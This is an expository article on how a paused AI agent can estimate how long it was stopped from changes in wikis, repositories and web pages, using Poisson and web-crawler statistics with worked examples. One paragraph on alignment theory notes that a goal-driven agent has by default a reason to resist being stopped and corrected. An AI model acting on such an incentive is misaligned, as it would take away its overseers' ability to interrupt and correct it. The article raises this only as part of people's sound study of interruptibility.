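# Estimating how long an AI agent was paused from changes in many sources

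## What a paused agent can learn from changes in its surroundings

An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model with tools, that carries out a task over many steps by reading files, searching the web and running commands. Operators can pause it and restart it a minute or a month later. If they restore its memory exactly as it was, nothing inside the agent records how long the pause lasted. During the pause, however, web pages have changed, programmers have added code to the repository, and someone has edited the shared files. An agent that knows how often each of these usually changes can estimate the length of the pause from the changes it finds.

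The pause (or gap) is the stretch of real time, of unknown length t, during which the agent does not run. A source is anything outside the agent whose state it can compare before and after the pause, such as a page, a repository or a file. A snapshot is the agent's record of a source's state just before the pause. Each source has a change rate, λ (lambda), which is its average number of changes per unit of time. The task is to estimate t from the snapshots, change rates and observed changes, and to judge roughly how wrong the estimate may be.

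### Why the gap leaves no trace inside the agent

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes only while it has tokens to process. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's operation into an active state, from the arrival of input to the end of the reply, and a standby state, in which it computes nothing. In the active state, a model could in principle judge time from the length of its own output, because it generates tokens at a fairly steady speed. It has no such measure during standby, and the number of incoming tokens is a poor guide to the wait, since a user may think for an hour and type ten words or paste ten pages in a second. A pause is a long standby, so the model can learn about its length only from the input that follows.

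An agent can tell how long it was paused from a clock or timestamp if it has one, can trust it and uses it, but agents often fail to use the one they have. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) found that models misjudge which information has gone stale even when every message has a timestamp. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found agents that looked up the date but kept helping the user prepare for an appointment that had already passed.

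The practical reason to care about t is that an agent's working text keeps each source as it was when the agent read it, even if the source has since changed. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026), an agent that maintains an online shop reads a configuration file in which free shipping starts at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent still answers that an order of 60 does not qualify. The paper also describes 40 question-answering tasks in which a file changed just after the agent had read it. With the old text left in place, three models each answered between 15 and 24 of the 40 correctly, whereas all three answered all 40 correctly when no file changed. Re-reading everything would fix this but take extra work. An agent with an estimate of t can re-read only the sources that have probably changed.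 *ChronoState* (2026) also treats whether old state is still usable as a decision that depends on elapsed time and cannot be made from the order of tokens alone.

The other reason comes from alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Researchers there want to be able to stop a system, inspect it and correct it without the stop itself affecting what the system does. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with such intervention, even though a goal-driven agent has by default a reason to resist. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that operators can repeatedly interrupt certain learning algorithms without teaching them to avoid or seek interruption. Both papers deal with an agent's incentives, not with the evidence it has about a pause. A designer who wants an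 agent to behave the same after a ten-minute stop and a three-week one should know that removing the clock still leaves the agent some information about how long it was stopped.

### Three kinds of observation

How much an agent can learn from a source depends on the record the source keeps. The useful distinctions between kinds of record come from *Crawling the Web* (Cho, 2001), a Stanford dissertation on crawlers, the programs that download web pages for search engines and return for fresh copies.

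Some sources, such as wikis and code repositories, keep a full history of edits or commits, from which the agent can get a change count, N, since its snapshot. Many web pages show only their current text. Comparing that text with the snapshot gives a changed-or-not record, which doesn't show how many times the page changed. Other sources show only the date of their last change.

To turn any of these into a length of time, the agent needs a model of how changes arrive. The usual starting point is the Poisson process, in which changes come independently at a fixed average rate and with no memory: a page that changed a minute ago is neither more nor less likely to change in the next minute than a page of the same rate that has sat untouched for a week. During a pause of length t the number of changes averages λt, and the probability of exactly k changes is

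P(N = k) = (λt)^k e^(−λt) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! stands for 1 × 2 × … × k. Setting k to zero leaves e^(−λt), the probability that the source has not changed at all. For a page with one change a day on average, that probability is 37 per cent after one day and 5 per cent after three.

A Poisson process is a fair first guess for how real web pages change. Cho found that for pages that changed every 10 or every 20 days on average, the intervals between changes were close to those expected from a Poisson process. Avrachenkov, Patil and Thoppe (2021), in *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages*, found the same for one much-edited Wikipedia page over five months. This is weak evidence about fast-changing pages in general, because Cho's crawler visited only once a day and could not detect how changes were spaced between visits.

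### One page, five changes

If a wiki page changes twice a day on average (λ = 2 per day) and an agent counts five changes since its snapshot when it resumes, the obvious estimate of the pause is 5/2 = 2.5 days.

Likelihood explains why the obvious estimate is right and how far to trust it. The formula above gives the probability of the observed number, k = 5, for each possible pause length t. This probability, treated as a function of t with k fixed at 5, is the likelihood of t.

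| Length of pause | Changes expected | Probability of exactly five |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 | 0.3% |
| 1 day | 2 | 3.6% |
| 2.5 days | 5 | 17.5% |
| 4 days | 8 | 9.2% |
| 5 days | 10 | 3.8% |
| 7 days | 14 | 0.4% |

The likelihood peaks at the maximum-likelihood estimate, t = N/λ, which is 2.5 days. The peak is broad. A pause of one day or five days would produce exactly five changes about a fifth as often as a pause of 2.5 days.

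A confidence interval puts limits on this range. If the pause had been shorter than 0.81 days (about 19 hours), five or more changes would have turned up less than 2.5 per cent of the time, so the agent treats such pauses as implausible. If it had been longer than 5.8 days, five or fewer changes would have turned up less than 2.5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore 0.81 to 5.8 days. This means that if the agent computed an interval this way after each of many pauses, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true length. To say how probable a particular length is, the agent would also have to know which lengths are common. If its operators nearly always restart it within a day, five changes are more likely to mean a busy day than a five-day pause.

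An interval from under a day to nearly six days is wide, but it is often good enough for deciding what to re-read. The chance that another source, not yet re-read, is unchanged is e^(−λt). If t is 2.5 days, a price list that changes once a month has a 92 per cent chance of being unchanged, and at the far end of the interval the chance is still 82 per cent.

If the page had kept no history, the agent would have known only that the text had changed, not that there had been five edits. The probability of at least one change is 1 − e^(−λt), which keeps rising with t, so the likelihood has no peak and the estimate is infinite. The agent can rule out only very short pauses, in this case those under about 37 minutes at the 95 per cent level. An unchanged page instead sets an upper limit on the pause, which is 1.5 days at this rate. A single record of whether a page changed therefore bounds t on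 only one side, and a usable estimate requires several sources, some changed and some not.

The date of the last change gives a far narrower range than the count of changes. Suppose the page shows that its latest edit came 2.2 days after the snapshot. The pause lasted at least that long. A Poisson source goes without a change for three times its average interval only 5 per cent of the time, so the agent can also set an upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, at 2.2 + 3/λ = 3.7 days. Adding the count would not narrow this range, because the earlier edits came before the last one however long the pause was. To use this method, the agent has to place both the edit and its own snapshot on one calendar, and has to trust the dates. An agent that can do this can often find today's date as well and calculate the pause directly.

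### The crawler's problem turned round

In the formulas for a change count and for a changed-or-not record, λ and t appear only as the product λt. Five changes are equally probable on a page that averages one change a day over five days, two a day over 2.5 days, or ten a day over twelve hours. Even a perfect count can't distinguish these cases, because it gives information only about the product. Estimating either factor requires information about the other from another source.

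A web crawler logs its visits to a page, so it knows the interval I between them, and its operators want the page's rate of change, λ, to schedule the next visit. Cho writes the probability of finding a page unchanged as e^(−λI). He estimates the ratio r = λ/f, where f = 1/I is the frequency of visits, and multiplies it by f to obtain λ. This ratio equals λI, the product of rate and time. A resumed agent can estimate the same product for its pause, then divide it by the λ it learned beforehand to obtain the length of the pause, t. If all N changes over a time t can be counted, the crawler estimates λ as N/t and the agent estimates t as N/λ.

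The formulas have the same defects here as in web crawling. Avrachenkov and colleagues point out that the maximum-likelihood estimate of a page's change rate is infinite as long as every visit finds a change. Likewise, if an agent finds that every page has changed, the changes give no upper limit on t, the length of its pause.

A crawler can visit a page a hundred times and average over the visits, but the agent has only one pause, so it uses many sources instead. Under the Poisson model, checking a hundred independent pages with the same rate once each after a pause of length t is as informative as checking one page after each of a hundred intervals of length t.

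The agent's estimate also depends on knowing how often the page changes. If it believes the page changes twice a day when it actually changes once, five changes will lead it to estimate a pause of 2.5 days instead of five. A month of earlier history, with some 60 changes, would let it estimate the rate to within about 13 per cent. A count of five varies by about 45 per cent, so the rate is the smaller source of error in the invented example. It becomes the larger one if the page changed faster or slower during the pause than before it.

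### Relatives of the paused agent

No published work appears to apply crawler statistics to a paused AI agent, and the formulas for t above are derived from Cho's model. But the same inference exists for other observers that lose track of time.

*Persistent Clocks for Batteryless Sensing Devices* (Hester, Tobias and colleagues, 2016) describes how tiny sensors that run on harvested energy and often lose power can estimate how long an outage lasted. Each power failure resets the sensor's clock to zero. The software method fills a region of memory with ones before the power fails. During the outage, more and more cells lose their value, and when the device restarts, it estimates the outage's length from the percentage that still hold a one. In the paper's experiments, the method was reliable from a few seconds up to several hours, though coarse. Each cell in effect records whether it has changed.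 The cells change in a more orderly way than web pages, however, because one falling supply voltage drives them all and each loses its value at its own threshold.

People seem to do something similar without noticing. Ahrens and Sahani (2011), in *Observers Exploit Stochastic Models of Sensory Change to Help Judge the Passage of Time*, modelled an observer who has snapshots of 12 fluctuating signals and knows how quickly such signals usually drift. Any one signal gave little information about the elapsed time, but the 12 together gave a likelihood with a clear peak, and over many simulated runs the average estimate matched the true duration. In the paper's experiments, volunteers judged durations more consistently when they watched a film of random, cloud-like noise than when they watched a single frozen frame. When the film ran fast, a given duration seemed about 10 per cent longer than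 when it ran slowly, the error that a wrong λ would produce.

In *Optimal time estimation and the clock uncertainty relation for stochastic processes*, Prech, Landi and colleagues (2024) consider an observer who registers every event but not when it happened. They prove that the order of the events then carries no information about the time elapsed. They also show that, over a long time t, the variance (the average squared error) of any unbiased estimate is at least t multiplied by the average wait from a random moment to the next event. In a Poisson process with rate λ, that wait is 1/λ, so the minimum variance is t/λ. The simple estimate N/λ has exactly this variance, so no other unbiased estimate based on the counts can be more precise. For the page with two changes a day and a pause of 2.5 days, the typical error is the square root of 2.5/2, or about 1.1 days. Only a higher rate will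 reduce that error. Adding sources raises the rate because, according to *Tomography of clock signals using the simplest possible reference* (2024), two Poisson processes counted together form a single Poisson process whose rate is the sum of the two.

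## Wikipedia and code repositories, where every change is counted

Pooling is simplest when every source keeps a full history, as wikis and code repositories do. The older entries show how fast each source usually changes. Most histories also date every change, but counts are still useful when the agent has only totals or version numbers, or can't rely on the dates.

### What real histories look like

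Avrachenkov and colleagues studied the Wikipedia page "Template talk: Did you know", where editors propose new articles for a column on the site's front page. Editors changed the page 4,043 times between 1 April and 31 August 2020, or 26.4 times a day. The paper gives the rate as 1.1098 without a unit, but that figure fits changes per hour.

An agent with this page as its only source could estimate a pause of 2.5 days fairly well. It would expect 66 edits, and a Poisson count typically varies by the square root of its average, here about 8, so the typical error would be 12 per cent, or about seven hours. After a pause of one hour, the agent would expect one edit but could easily find none or three. Error in the rate would matter little for either pause, because 4,043 past edits determine the rate to within about 1.6 per cent, as long as people keep editing the page at the same rate.

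Avrachenkov and colleagues used a Q-Q plot to check whether the edits followed a Poisson process. The plot sorts the observed intervals between edits by length and compares them with the lengths expected from an exponential distribution, which waiting times follow in a Poisson process. The points fell close to the diagonal, as they should if the two distributions match. But the plot covered only one page, picked from a list of frequently edited ones, and a Q-Q plot ignores the order of the intervals. If short intervals tend to follow short ones, the plot looks the same, but the number of edits in a 2.5-day period varies more than it would in a Poisson process.

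Code repositories fit the Poisson model less well. *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects* (2014) measured the time between successive commits (sets of edits that a programmer records together) by the same person. Half of all commits came within 100 minutes of that person's previous one, and the distribution had peaks every 24 hours. People who commit several times in an afternoon and return at the same hour the next day would produce such peaks. A Poisson process wouldn't, because longer intervals in one are always rarer than shorter ones, and neither would a mix of fast and slow committers who each follow a Poisson process.

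*Dynamics of Open-Source Software Developer's Commit Behavior* (2013) describes research that found similar bursts, with long idle periods between them, in many other human activities. One proposed explanation is that people do urgent tasks at once and leave a few unimportant ones for a very long time. The paper also notes that few statistical analyses of commit timing existed. Because commits come in bursts, a hundred commits give a less precise estimate of elapsed time than a hundred independent changes would, and the error formulas below understate the error for a repository with few contributors.

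### Running numbers as counters

The agent can sometimes count changes by subtracting one number from another. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, numbers the revisions of all pages on a wiki in one sequence. Subversion, a system for keeping versions of code, raises a repository's revision number by one at each commit. GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, numbers each repository's issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in a single series. If the newest item was number 8,210 at the snapshot and is number 8,247 when the agent resumes, people have opened 37 issues and pull requests. Git, the most widely used version system, labels commits with hashes, which are strings of characters in no numerical order, so the agent has to count the entries in the log.

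A site-wide revision count can rise far faster than any one page changes. Suppose a wiki receives two edits a second. Over 2.5 days it would gain 432,000 revisions, and under the Poisson model that count would vary by only 0.15 per cent, equivalent to about five minutes. Almost all the error in the estimated pause would come from the editing rate, which nobody knows to within 0.15 per cent for a particular weekend.

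Subtraction works only if the agent reads the newest number in the series both times. A rarely edited wiki page shows the number from its last edit, which may be weeks old, so the difference between two readings of that page counts the changes made between two of its edits, not between the snapshot and the restart. Some series also skip numbers, or jump when someone imports a batch of old material. An agent that uses a wiki-wide number must not add the edits to individual pages, because the number already includes them.

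### One estimate from all the counts

The model for many sources also comes from work on crawlers. *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (Avrachenkov, Patil and Thoppe, 2020) assumes that each page changes independently, as a Poisson process with its own constant rate. Suppose for now that the resumed agent knows these rates, λ₁, λ₂, …, and has the counts N₁, N₂, ….

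Because the sources are independent, the likelihood of t is the product of the Poisson probabilities of the separate counts:

L(t) = [(λ₁t)^N₁ e^(−λ₁t) / N₁!] × [(λ₂t)^N₂ e^(−λ₂t) / N₂!] × …

Each source contributes a power of t and an exponential in t. Multiplying these together adds up the exponents:

L(t) = C × t^N × e^(−Λt)

Here N is the total number of changes in all sources and Λ (capital lambda) is the sum of their rates. C collects the remaining factors, the powers of the rates and the factorials, none of which depend on t. To find the peak, take the logarithm, which is N ln t − Λt plus a constant, and set its slope, N/t − Λ, to zero. This gives the pooled estimate:

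t = N / Λ

The separate counts appear only in C, so two agents with the same sources and the same total number of changes will reach the same estimate and interval, even if one found most of its changes on a wiki and the other found most in a repository.

Taken alone, a change on a page that people edit once a year suggests a longer pause than a change on a page they edit every hour. But once the agent knows the total number of changes, where they fell gives no further information about the length of the pause, because each change falls on source i with probability λᵢ/Λ whether the pause lasted an hour or a month. Finding one of 100 changes on the yearly page would be surprising, but equally surprising for every value of t.

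Prech and colleagues reach the same estimate from a more general problem, which they introduce with a castaway who uses the waves, the sun and a heartbeat to judge how long a fish has been cooking. In their model, the rate of events depends on the state a system is in. For long times, the best estimate of the elapsed time is the sum, over all events, of the average wait in the state the system was in just before each one. Similarly, if a repository gets 20 commits a day in normal weeks and two a day in the freeze before a release, a commit made during the freeze adds half a day to the estimate, and any other commit adds 72 minutes. When the total rate Λ is constant, every event adds 1/Λ, so the estimate from N events is N/Λ.

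### A hundred changes at forty a day

An agent might track 42 sources (all the numbers here are illustrative). One is a wiki page that changes 24 times a day, and another is a repository with 12 commits a day. The other 40 are reference files that each change once every ten days, so together they add four changes a day. The combined rate is Λ = 40 changes per day. When the agent resumes, it counts 100 changes. Each represents 1/40 of a day, or 36 minutes, so the pooled estimate of the pause is 100/40 = 2.5 days.

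The exact 95 per cent interval is calculated the same way as for a single page. If the expected number of changes were below 81.4, a count of 100 or more would come up less than 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were above 121.6, a count of 100 or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing both limits by 40 gives an interval of 2.0 to 3.0 days, compared with 0.81 to 5.8 days for the single page with five changes.

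The estimate's precision depends on the spread of a Poisson count. The total number of changes has an average of Λt and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(Λt), so the relative standard error of the estimate is √(Λt)/(Λt) = 1/√(Λt). The values below are for 40 changes a day.

| Length of pause | Changes expected | Typical error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.7 | 46 minutes | 77% |
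| 6 hours | 10 | 1.9 hours | 32% |
| 1 day | 40 | 3.8 hours | 16% |
| 2.5 days | 100 | 6 hours | 10% |
| 3 weeks | 840 | 17 hours | 3.5% |

The error in hours grows more slowly than the pause, so the relative error shrinks as the pause gets longer. *Ultimate Kinetic Uncertainty Relation and Optimal Performance of Stochastic Clocks* (2024) finds the same pattern, over long times, for a broad class of clocks driven by random events.

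The agent needs four times the combined rate of changes to halve the relative error for a pause of a given length. In the model, the error is the same whether the extra changes come from one busy source or from hundreds of quiet ones. In practice, many sources are safer, because any single source may change its pace without warning.

### Why averaging the separate estimates does worse

Pooling the changes works better than estimating t from each source and averaging the results. Suppose the 100 changes consist of 57 edits to the wiki page, 29 commits and one change in each of 14 reference files. The wiki page gives 57/24 = 2.4 days, and the repository gives 29/12, also 2.4 days. Each of the 14 changed files gives 10 days, since a file changes once in ten days on average, and each of the 26 unchanged files gives zero. The average of the 42 estimates is 3.4 days, while the pooled estimate is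 2.5, close to the 2.4 from the two most informative sources.

The plain average is imprecise because it gives a reference file as much weight as the wiki page, which changes 240 times as often. For a pause of 2.5 days, the typical error of a single source's estimate, √(t/λᵢ), is about eight hours for the wiki page and five days for a reference file. The plain average of all 42 estimates has a typical error of 0.75 days, three times the pooled estimate's 0.25 days. Adding a very slow source can make the average less precise, but under the model it always makes the pooled estimate slightly more precise.

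A better average weights each estimate by its source's share of the total rate, λᵢ/Λ. The rates cancel, since (λᵢ/Λ) × (Nᵢ/λᵢ) = Nᵢ/Λ, and summing over all sources gives the pooled estimate, N/Λ. The plain average is equally accurate only when all the sources have the same rate.

### Learning the rates from the days before

An agent rarely knows its sources' rates exactly and usually has to estimate them from the same histories. Suppose its records show 400 changes in the ten days before the snapshot. The estimated rate is again 40 a day, but a count of 400 typically varies by 20, so the rate is uncertain by 5 per cent. The agent's interval for t must allow for this error as well as for the chance variation in the 100 later changes.

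It can get one without estimating the rate at all. Call the known stretch before the pause T, here ten days, and the number of changes in it M, here 400. If the combined rate stayed the same throughout, the 500 changes are scattered at random over T + t days, and each has the same probability of falling within the pause:

p = t / (t + T)

The number that do fall within it follows a binomial distribution, the one that describes the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin:

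P(N of N + M) = (N + M)! / (N! M!) × p^N × (1 − p)^M

The rate Λ has cancelled out. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (Cousins, Hymes and Tucker, 2009) sets out the algebra behind this step. The joint probability of two Poisson counts equals the Poisson probability of their total multiplied by the binomial probability of how that total is split between them. Only the binomial part depends on the ratio of the two averages. For the agent, that ratio is Λt to ΛT, which is the same as t to T.

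The most likely value of p is 100/500, or 0.2. Rearranging the formula for p gives t = T × p/(1 − p), which is 10 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.5 days, as before. For the interval, the agent can use a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which applies the same 2.5 per cent rule to the binomial distribution. If p were below 0.166, 100 or more of the 500 changes would fall within the pause less than 2.5 per cent of the time. If p were above 0.238, 100 or fewer would do so less than 2.5 per cent of the time. In days, these limits are 2.0 and 3.1.

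Not knowing the rate has therefore added little error. The relative standard error is approximately √(1/N + 1/M), or 11.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for known rates. A one-day baseline, with 40 changes, would have raised it to 18.7 per cent. A hundred-day baseline would have lowered it only to 10.1 per cent, and the sources may have been changing at a different rate in the earlier part of that period.

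The agent doesn't need to know the rates of the individual sources either. Whatever a source's rate, each of its changes falls within the pause with the same probability, t/(t + T), so the agent can add the counts of fast and slow sources together. A reference file that changed once in the ten days gives an almost useless estimate of its own rate. But these errors are independent, so they partly cancel and leave only the 5 per cent uncertainty in the total of 400, though an error in the same direction for every source would not cancel.

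Physicists use the same mathematics in the on/off problem. They count particles in a region where a signal may be present ("on") and in one with only background ("off"). They know how the background in the two regions compares and test whether the "on" region contains an excess. The agent instead assumes that there is no excess and solves for the ratio of the two exposures. The *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (2024) explains that the calculation may treat the total, here 500, as fixed because the total affects how precisely the ratio can be known but carries no information about the ratio itself. Przyborowski and Wilenski based a statistical test on this in 1940. According to *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, gamma-ray astronomers and particle physicists largely overlooked the test, although they needed it.

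The choice of interval matters most when there are few changes. A popular shortcut, the Wald interval, takes the estimated p and adds and subtracts about two standard errors. Cousins and colleagues rank it among the worst of the common methods. With 100 changes out of 500, it also gives 2.0 to 3.1 days. But if the agent resumes and finds no changes, the estimated p and its standard error are both zero, so the Wald interval contains only a pause of exactly zero. In that case, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a sensible upper limit of 2.2 hours.

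Clopper–Pearson intervals have the opposite fault of being somewhat too wide. Because counts are whole numbers, the method can't give exactly 95 per cent coverage, so it gives at least that much. Cousins and colleagues recommend it where coverage must never fall below the stated level. Where it is enough for coverage to match that level on average, they found that a variant called mid-P, which includes only half the probability of the observed count in each tail, does very well.

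### If the sources changed pace

This method assumes that the sources change at the same rates during the pause as before it. If every source in the example sped up by 25 per cent when the pause began, 100 changes would mean a pause of two days. That is the lower limit of the interval of 2.0 to 3.1 days, which allows for chance but not for changes in rate.

The pooled estimate uses only the total number of changes, but the agent can detect some changes of pace from the separate counts. Suppose it finds 60 wiki edits, 10 changes in the reference files and 70 commits, the last number being high because the programmers were preparing a release. The total of 140 gives 3.5 days. At the usual rates, the repository should account for about 42 of the 140 changes, and chance would raise that to 70 less than once in 100,000 pauses. The agent can conclude that the repository's rate has changed and leave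 the repository out of the estimate. The other sources made 70 changes at a combined rate of 28 a day, which gives 2.5 days.

This check fails when all the sources speed up or slow down together, as they might over a public holiday. Each source then keeps its usual share of the total, so the counts look the same as they would after a longer or shorter pause with changes at the normal rate.

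## The Stanford crawl, where a page is only known to have changed or not

If a page keeps no public history, comparing two visits shows only whether it changed between them. The standard methods for working with such records grew out of an experiment that Junghoo Cho and his adviser, Hector Garcia-Molina, ran at Stanford University in 1999. Their crawler visited about 720,000 pages every day for four months.

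### What the crawler found

Cho started from the 400 most popular sites in an earlier Stanford crawl, judging popularity by links from other sites. He asked their webmasters for permission, and 270 remained. Of these, 132 were commercial (.com) and 78 belonged to universities and colleges (.edu). The crawler followed links from each site's front page until it had 3,000 pages. It had no time for more because it ran only at night and waited at least ten seconds between requests to the same site.

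Warren, Wilkinson and López-Ortiz (2005), in *URL-Enhanced Adaptive Page-Refresh Models*, tabulate the results by domain. Some columns don't add up to exactly 100 per cent.

| Average time between changes | All pages | .com | .net and .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day or less | 24% | 42% | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 to 7 days | 15% | 21% | 20% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 to 4 weeks | 15% | 14% | 22% | 16% | 20% |
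| 1 to 4 months | 16% | 12% | 13% | 24% | 22% |
| Over 4 months | 30% | 14% | 34% | 50% | 53% |

The top and bottom rows are open-ended because the crawl visited each page once a day for four months. A page that had changed at every visit might change once a day or once a minute, and a page that never changed during the crawl might change once a year or never.

With rates this uneven, an agent can't use one average rate for all its pages. In the Stanford data, more than 20 per cent of the pages changed in a day, but it took about 50 days for half of them to change or disappear. If every page had the same rate, a half-life of 50 days would mean that 1.4 per cent changed in a day. An agent that assumed this single rate and found 20 per cent of its pages changed after a one-day pause would estimate the pause at 16 days.

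The percentages are out of date. Cho cites an estimate of 800 million public web pages for early 1999, whereas Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) write of trillions in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*. Since 2024, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often page content changes. Even Busa-Fekete and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, run their experiments on a dataset from 2019. To collect it, a crawler revisited 18.5 million pages intensively over two weeks.

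The closest recent figure is for page addresses rather than content. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) compares 15 half-yearly crawls of German university sites from 2013 to 2021 and finds that about 27 per cent of addresses turn over each year. At that rate, fewer than 2 per cent would vanish during a three-week pause, so missing pages would be little help in estimating any pause shorter than several months.

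The percentages are more outdated than the methods. Busa-Fekete and colleagues still call the Poisson process the most standard assumption in the field, and still describe a visit to a page as giving a single bit, changed or unchanged.

### The changes that a crawler misses

A crawler that visits a page n times and finds it changed on X of those visits might estimate the number of changes per visit interval as X/n. This estimate is too low, because two or more changes between visits count as one. Grimes and Ford (2008), in *Estimation of Web Page Change Rates*, illustrate the problem with a page that changes seven times. A crawler that makes eight evenly spaced visits detects six of the changes, while one that makes four visits detects four. The second crawler finds a change on every visit, so its log contains no evidence of the other three.

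Cho calculates the error in terms of r, the true average number of changes between visits. The probability of finding a change is 1 − e^(−r), so X/n averages 1 − e^(−r) instead of r. If a page changes once a week and the crawler visits every two weeks, r is 2 but X/n averages only 0.86, which is 57 per cent too low. More visits at the same interval don't reduce the error, because they miss the same proportion of changes on average. To keep the error under 10 per cent, the crawler has to visit about five times as often as the page changes.

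The cure is to work from the visits that found no change. Their share of all visits estimates e^(−r), and taking the natural logarithm recovers r:

r = −ln(unchanged / n)

If 70 of 100 visits find the page unchanged, the formula gives 0.36 changes per interval, while X/n gives 0.30. The formula's estimate is higher because it allows for hidden changes. As the crawler makes more visits, the estimate approaches the true rate.

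The formula breaks down when every visit finds a change, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Cho therefore adds a small constant to both parts of the fraction. He expands the average of the estimate as a series in r and picks the constant that makes it equal r as closely as possible when r is small. The best value is close to 0.5 for any number of visits:

r = −ln((unchanged + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

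With 20 visits, this estimate is less than 10 per cent off on average if r is below 3.5. With 80 visits, the limit rises to 5.

Cho tested the correction on the Stanford data. He picked pages that had changed slowly enough for the daily crawler to catch most of their changes, then simulated a crawler that visited only once a week. For 83 per cent of the pages, the corrected formula came closer than X/n to the rate calculated from the full record. Its average error was about 15 per cent, compared with more than 35 per cent for X/n. It also did better in simulations where the waiting times between changes were either somewhat more regular or somewhat less regular than in a Poisson process.

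The hidden changes also affect an agent that takes its change rates from someone else's log. If the log's owner visited the weekly page every two weeks and estimated its rate with X/n, the recorded rate is 0.43 changes a week instead of 1. The agent divides by this rate to estimate the length of its pause, so its estimate is 2.3 times as long as it should be.

### Fifty pages after one pause

The crawler's n visits to one page become, for the agent, one visit to each of n pages. If all the pages have the same rate λ, the share still unchanged after a pause of length t estimates e^(−λt). Cho's formula then gives λt in place of r, and dividing by λ gives the pause:

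t = −ln((unchanged + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) / λ

Suppose an agent has snapshots of 50 pages that each change once a week on average, and finds on resuming that 20 have changed and 30 have not. The fraction is 30.5/50.5, and its negative logarithm is 0.504. Since λ is one change a week, t is 0.504 weeks, or 3.5 days. Dividing the 20 changes by the expected 50 changes a week would give only 2.8 days.

The number of unchanged pages follows a binomial distribution, so the standard error of t, in units of 1/λ, is √((1 − q)/(nq)), where q is the share unchanged. With q = 0.6 and n = 50, this is 0.115 weeks, or 0.8 days. For a 95 per cent interval, the agent can apply the Clopper–Pearson method to the 30 unchanged pages out of 50. This gives limits for q of 0.45 and 0.74, which correspond to pauses of 5.6 and 2.1 days. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the same drop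 in q takes longer when fewer unchanged pages remain.

The agent loses little accuracy by not having full histories when the pause is short. Fifty pages that each change once a week on average make about 25 changes in 3.5 days, and counting them all would give a standard error of 0.7 days instead of 0.8. Few pages change more than once in that time, so the agent misses few changes. After a three-week pause, only two or three of the 50 pages would still be unchanged, and the standard error would be 4.3 days, compared with 1.7 days from full counts.

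If all 50 pages had changed, the formula would give 4.6 weeks, but only because of the added 0.5. The record would still set no upper limit on the pause.

### Fast and slow pages together

Pages usually have different rates, so the share that changed is not enough and the agent has to go back to the likelihood. For independent pages, this is the product of the separate probabilities of change and of no change:

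L(t) = product over changed pages of (1 − e^(−λt)) × product over unchanged pages of e^(−λt)

To find the peak, take the logarithm and set its slope to zero. Each unchanged page contributes −λt to the logarithm, so it contributes −λ to the slope. Each changed page contributes ln(1 − e^(−λt)), whose slope is λe^(−λt)/(1 − e^(−λt)), or more simply λ/(e^(λt) − 1). The slope is zero when the two groups balance:

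sum over changed pages of λ/(e^(λt) − 1) = sum over unchanged pages of λ

The right-hand side is fixed, while the left-hand side falls steadily from infinity towards zero as t grows. So if at least one page has changed and at least one has not, exactly one value of t solves the equation. There is no general formula for it, but a computer or a person with a calculator can approximate it by trial and error.

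Cho derived the same equation for a different unknown. His crawler visits one page at irregular intervals I and wants the page's rate:

sum over changed intervals of I/(e^(λI) − 1) = sum over unchanged intervals of I

The two equations differ only in whether the rate of change or the elapsed time is known. In Cho's example, a crawler visits a page after gaps of 6, 4, 3 and 7 hours and finds it changed after the 6-hour and 3-hour gaps. The estimated rate is 0.133 changes an hour, or 2.67 changes in 20 hours, although the crawler detected only two. If four pages instead change 6, 4, 3 and 7 times a day, and only the first and third have changed since the pause began, the same calculation gives an estimated pause of 0.133 days, or 3.2 hours.

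A larger illustrative case shows how fast and slow pages both contribute to the estimate. An agent tracks ten news pages that each change once a day and 40 reference pages that each change once every ten days. When it resumes, it finds that nine news pages and six reference pages have changed. The unchanged pages are one news page, with a rate of 1 a day, and 34 reference pages, with a combined rate of 3.4 a day, so the right-hand side is 4.4. The agent then tries different values of t on the left-hand side.

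| Trial pause | Changed news pages | Changed reference pages | Sum (should be 4.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| 1.5 days | 2.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 1.9 days | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 2 days | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 3 days | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The sum reaches 4.4 at 1.91 days, with a standard error of about half a day. This pooled estimate is more precise than the estimate from the news pages alone, 2.3 days with an error of 0.9, or from the reference pages alone, 1.6 days with an error of 0.7. Treating the 15 changed pages as 15 changes and dividing by the combined rate of 14 a day would have given only 1.1 days, because several of the news pages had probably changed more than once.

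With full counts, only the total number of changes matters, as the example with the wiki and the repository showed. With changed-or-not records, the agent must also record which pages changed. If five news pages and ten reference pages had changed, the total would still have been 15, but the estimate would have been 1.4 days.

The agent also has to keep the pages that didn't change, because they provide the whole right-hand side of the equation and the estimate would be infinite without them. For a search engine, a visit to an unchanged page is wasted, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 53 per cent of major search engines' crawling traffic goes on such visits.

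### The most informative rate

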